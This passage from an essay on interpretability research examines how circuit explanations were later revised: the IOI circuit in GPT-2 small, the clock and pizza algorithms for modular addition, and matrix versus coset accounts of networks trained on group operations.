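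| Times "Mary" occurs | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | none added |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit does better than the model it is meant to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. On the original sentences, only the second "John" had an important effect through the duplicate token heads, so running the circuit means ablating the connections from every other word to those heads. As a result, the circuit can't detect that "Mary" is also repeated, and it always suppresses "John". S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the circuit.

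Nainani and colleagues then repeated the original search on the new sentences. The resulting circuits kept all 26 heads and 110 connections of the old circuit. They added 10 connections for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third, which brought the circuits to 77% and 78% of the full model's logit difference. The researchers started the search from the old circuit, which made finding it again more likely, but they also measured the direct effects of all the model's other heads and found no new name movers.

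So the list of heads and most of their roles survived, but the circuit gained connections and the algorithm failed as stated. This is the reverse of an account whose structure is right despite mistaken labels. The S-inhibition heads could suppress either name, so "steers away from the repeated name" described each head's contribution well but was not enough to predict the model's answer. Nainani and colleagues only partly explain how the model chooses. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 mostly attend to the second "John" even in the full model. The model also does better when "Mary" comes before "John", perhaps because head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name comes first.

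### The model's own mistakes

The circuit also fails to reproduce most of the model's errors on ordinary IOI sentences. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 sentences. With everything else replaced by averages, Wang and colleagues' circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Only two answers are possible, so the circuit chose the right name on the other 84.8%.

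Zhang and colleagues found that the circuit reproduced the model's errors less reliably than correct answers the model had reached by equally narrow margins. Errors often have narrow margins, which let a small inaccuracy in the circuit change the answer, but this does not fully explain the gap. Circuits from three automated methods had the same weakness, reproducing between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors. The average logit difference does not reveal this weakness because errors are so rare.

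Zhang and colleagues then searched for the missing parts and added 63 nodes to the circuit, each an attention head at a particular position in the sentence. On a new set of 26,000 sentences with 225 errors, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, compared with 14.2% for the original. Agreement on the other sentences fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with a similar structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors, so the circuit's larger size alone doesn't explain the improvement.

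They traced the 137 newly reproduced errors to two kinds of missing input:

- The object in the sentence affects the S-inhibition heads. When Zhang and colleagues took the information from the added heads at the object's position and replaced it with what "snack" would have produced, the circuit gave the right name on 107 of the 137 sentences. If they held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared.
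- Heads in the first layer affect the name movers' *keys*, which together with the queries determine where a head attends. Restoring the keys at the right name's position reproduced 35 of the errors. Wang and colleagues hadn't investigated these keys because they thought the keys probably held little information about the task.

So even the well-tested label "carries the repeated name and its position" omits something that affects the S-inhibition heads. The omitted factor changes few answers, and Zhang and colleagues don't know which aspect of the object is responsible. But the omission matters to someone who wants to use the circuit to explain why the model fails.

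| Claim | Original version | What later work changed | How researchers found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 26 heads | Kept them all, and added heads at other positions to explain errors | Comparing answers on the model's errors |
| Wiring | Repetition signals reach the name movers through the S-inhibition heads | Added connections from name movers to negative heads, from repeated mentions of "Mary", and from the object | Patching single inputs, and trying new sentences |
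| Role | Negative heads lower the scores of names | They lower the score of any predicted word that has already occurred | Ordinary web text and the head's weights |
| Content | S-inhibition heads carry a name and a position | The object also has some influence | Replacing information about the object |
| Algorithm | Discard any name that occurs twice | Fails when both names are repeated | Extra mentions of "Mary" |

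### Clock and pizza

In modular addition, numbers wrap around, so 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 that a small transformer trained on this task places the numbers around circles and adds their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed that a similar network can use the same circles differently.

They trained two one-layer transformers to add numbers that wrap round at 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other gave every position the same attention. In both, the *embedding* of a number a, which is the list of numbers that represents it on entry to the network, contained several pairs of coordinates of the form

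(cos(wa), sin(wa))

Each circle has its own step size w. On a 12-hour clock, the usual step is 30 degrees. Both networks give every candidate answer c a score and choose the highest. The *clock* algorithm adds the angles of the two inputs, a and b, and compares the sum with the angle of c:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

This is largest when c is the right answer. Adding the angles requires multiplying the coordinates of a by those of b, which attention can do. The *pizza* algorithm instead starts by averaging the two points:

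average = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The average lies on a line whose direction depends on the sum, at a distance from the centre that depends on the difference. Later steps double the angle but keep the distance, so the score is

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This needs an absolute value instead of a product, and the simple nonlinear functions in an MLP can easily compute an absolute value. The two algorithms can be compared on three pairs of numbers that add to 8 on a 12-hour clock.

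| a, b | Clock score for 8 | Clock score for 9 | Pizza score for 8 | Pizza score for 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2, 6 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 1, 7 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle. The pizza algorithm then gives every candidate a score of 0, so the scores don't identify the right answer, while the clock algorithm still works. With 59 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite still get low scores. The network compensates by using several circles, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one usually isn't on another. The network with uniform attention got 32.8% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues let it use only one circle, and 91.4% when they let it use three.

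The scores show which algorithm each network uses. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula accounted for 99.2% of the variance in the scores of the network with uniform attention, and the clock formula for 75.4%. If nobody had thought of the pizza formula, the clock formula's fit might have seemed fairly good. The two formulas have a correlation of about 0.9 over all combinations of a, b and c, so either one will fit fairly well if the other is true.

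A more specific test is whether the right answer's score depends on the difference between a and b. Zhong and colleagues measured how much this score varies among pairs with the same difference, as a fraction of how much it varies overall. The fraction was 0.17 with uniform attention, so the difference largely determines the score in that case. With ordinary attention, the fraction was 0.85.

| Claim | Clock network | Pizza network |
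|---|---|---|
| Membership | Embeddings, attention, MLP | The same |
| Wiring | Both numbers feed one joint computation | The same |
| Role | Attention helps to multiply coordinates | Attention only averages, and the MLP supplies the absolute value |
| Content | Embeddings represent numbers as angles | The same |
| Algorithm | Add the angles | Average the points, then double the angle |

Nanda and colleagues were right about their own network, since Zhong and colleagues agree that networks like it use the clock algorithm. The inference from circular embeddings to that algorithm failed because the embeddings, though correctly described for both networks, didn't determine which algorithm the network used. Here too, a description of a component held up better than a claim about structure. Many later studies have also found circular embeddings, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls them a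 robust regularity. They aren't universal, because Zhong and colleagues also found networks that arranged the numbers along lines and other curves.

### Two algorithms or one

More recently, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) disputed that clock and pizza are different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they grouped all the neurons that belong to each circle and studied each group as a single object. After comparing hundreds of circuits, they concluded that networks with uniform and ordinary attention carry out the same algorithm, using representations with equivalent shapes.

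*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a common algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies, for example, that the remainders on dividing by 3 and by 4 together identify any number from 0 to 11. If the remainders are 2 and 0, the number must be 8. This doesn't work directly with 59, which is prime, but neurons can respond to numbers that are *almost* evenly spaced. In one pizza network, neurons with a frequency of 15 that respond strongly to a number also respond strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it, because 59 ÷ 15 is about 3.93. Several groups of neurons with different spacings can then together pick out one answer. The paper finds the same pattern in a clock network.

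These accounts keep the difference that Zhong and colleagues measured but describe it as a difference in how networks implement one algorithm. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain what such networks have in common, and neurons with no regular spacing would count against the shared account. But the pizza formula predicts that a pizza network with one circle will fail on nearly opposite numbers, and the shared account doesn't. Whether the algorithm was revised or only redescribed therefore depends on how much detail the word "algorithm" covers. Researchers would need to state that in advance for the claim to be testable.

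### Matrices and cosets

Modular addition is one example of a *group*, a set with an operation that combines any two elements and can always be undone. Another is the set of ways to shuffle some cups, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks trained on group operations represent each element as a matrix, multiply the matrices, and compare the result with each possible answer. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Dashiell Stander and colleagues proposed instead that neurons detect whether an element belongs to certain subsets called *cosets*.

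A small example with three cups shows how both accounts can fit. There are six ways to shuffle the cups. The two shuffles that leave the first cup in place form a subgroup, and the two that move it to position 2 form one of its cosets. One can also write any shuffle g as a matrix M(g), with a 1 in row i and column j if g moves the cup at position j to position i, and a 0 otherwise.

Suppose a neuron is active exactly when a shuffle moves the first cup to position 2. Someone could say that it represents the entry in row 2, column 1 of the matrix, or that it detects a coset. Both labels are true of all six shuffles, so recording the neuron's activity can't show that one is right and the other wrong.

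The accounts also agree on the next step in this example. If we do shuffle b and then shuffle a, multiplying the matrices gives

M(ab)₃₁ = M(a)₃₁ × M(b)₁₁ + M(a)₃₂ × M(b)₂₁ + M(a)₃₃ × M(b)₃₁

The result is 1 if the first cup ends up at position 3. Each product checks one place where b might have left the cup, and only one of them can be 1. The middle product, for instance, checks whether b moves the cup to position 2 and a moves whatever is there to position 3. This is the same as checking whether the two shuffles belong to matching cosets. A network could compute each product without multiplying, by adding its two entries, subtracting 1 and setting negative results to zero.

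The accounts differ in other cases, such as modular addition, where the matrices are rotations whose entries are cosines and sines instead of 0s and 1s. A group with 59 elements also has no smaller groups inside it except the trivial one, so its only useful cosets are approximate, like the evenly spaced numbers in the pizza network.

Activations that match the entries of a matrix support a claim about what the activations represent, and final scores that match those of a matrix product support a claim about the result. Neither match shows that the network multiplies matrices. Similarly, showing that neurons respond to cosets doesn't refute the claim that they represent matrix entries, because they may do both.

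Wu, Jaburi and colleagues concluded in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) that both earlier accounts were partly right. Their explanation uses what they call ρ-sets, sets of vectors that the group's matrices rearrange among themselves. With the three cups, the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) form such a set. The matrices come from the first account, and the shuffles that send one vector to another form a coset, as in the second account.

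Wu and colleagues then used their explanation to construct compact proofs of the networks' accuracy. Like other proofs of this kind, these check the steps from the activations to the answer but not the labels given to the neurons, so they are compatible with either description of the neuron that is active when the first cup moves to position 2.

The dispute was about role, content and algorithm, and someone who changed their mind about one of these usually had to reconsider the others. Membership and wiring were hardly disputed, because a network with one hidden layer leaves little room to disagree about which parts are connected.

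### How far three cases go

None of these cases pairs a correct structure with an entirely wrong label. The negative heads in GPT-2 small come closest, but their original label was true on the sentences that Wang and colleagues studied, and correcting it added an arrow to the diagram. The cases do show that a claim isn't safer than a description of a part just because it is structural. Later researchers challenged or revised the algorithm in all three cases, while some descriptions of parts, such as the name movers' copying and the circular embeddings, lasted much better.

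The persistence of the 26 heads across studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because Nainani et al. and Zhang et al. both started from those heads and looked for what to add. Automated searches that start from the whole network can return circuits with very little in common.

Most of the corrections to the IOI account also came from looking at cases that the original averages left out or hid, such as web text, extra names and rare mistakes. A description may therefore have survived only because it was tested on fewer kinds of input.

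Three cases can't show how often structural accounts survive a correction. Researchers returned to these networks because they were small and already well known, and nobody has examined most published circuits as closely. A larger sample would need to include explanations that held up under re-examination, which are less likely to draw attention.
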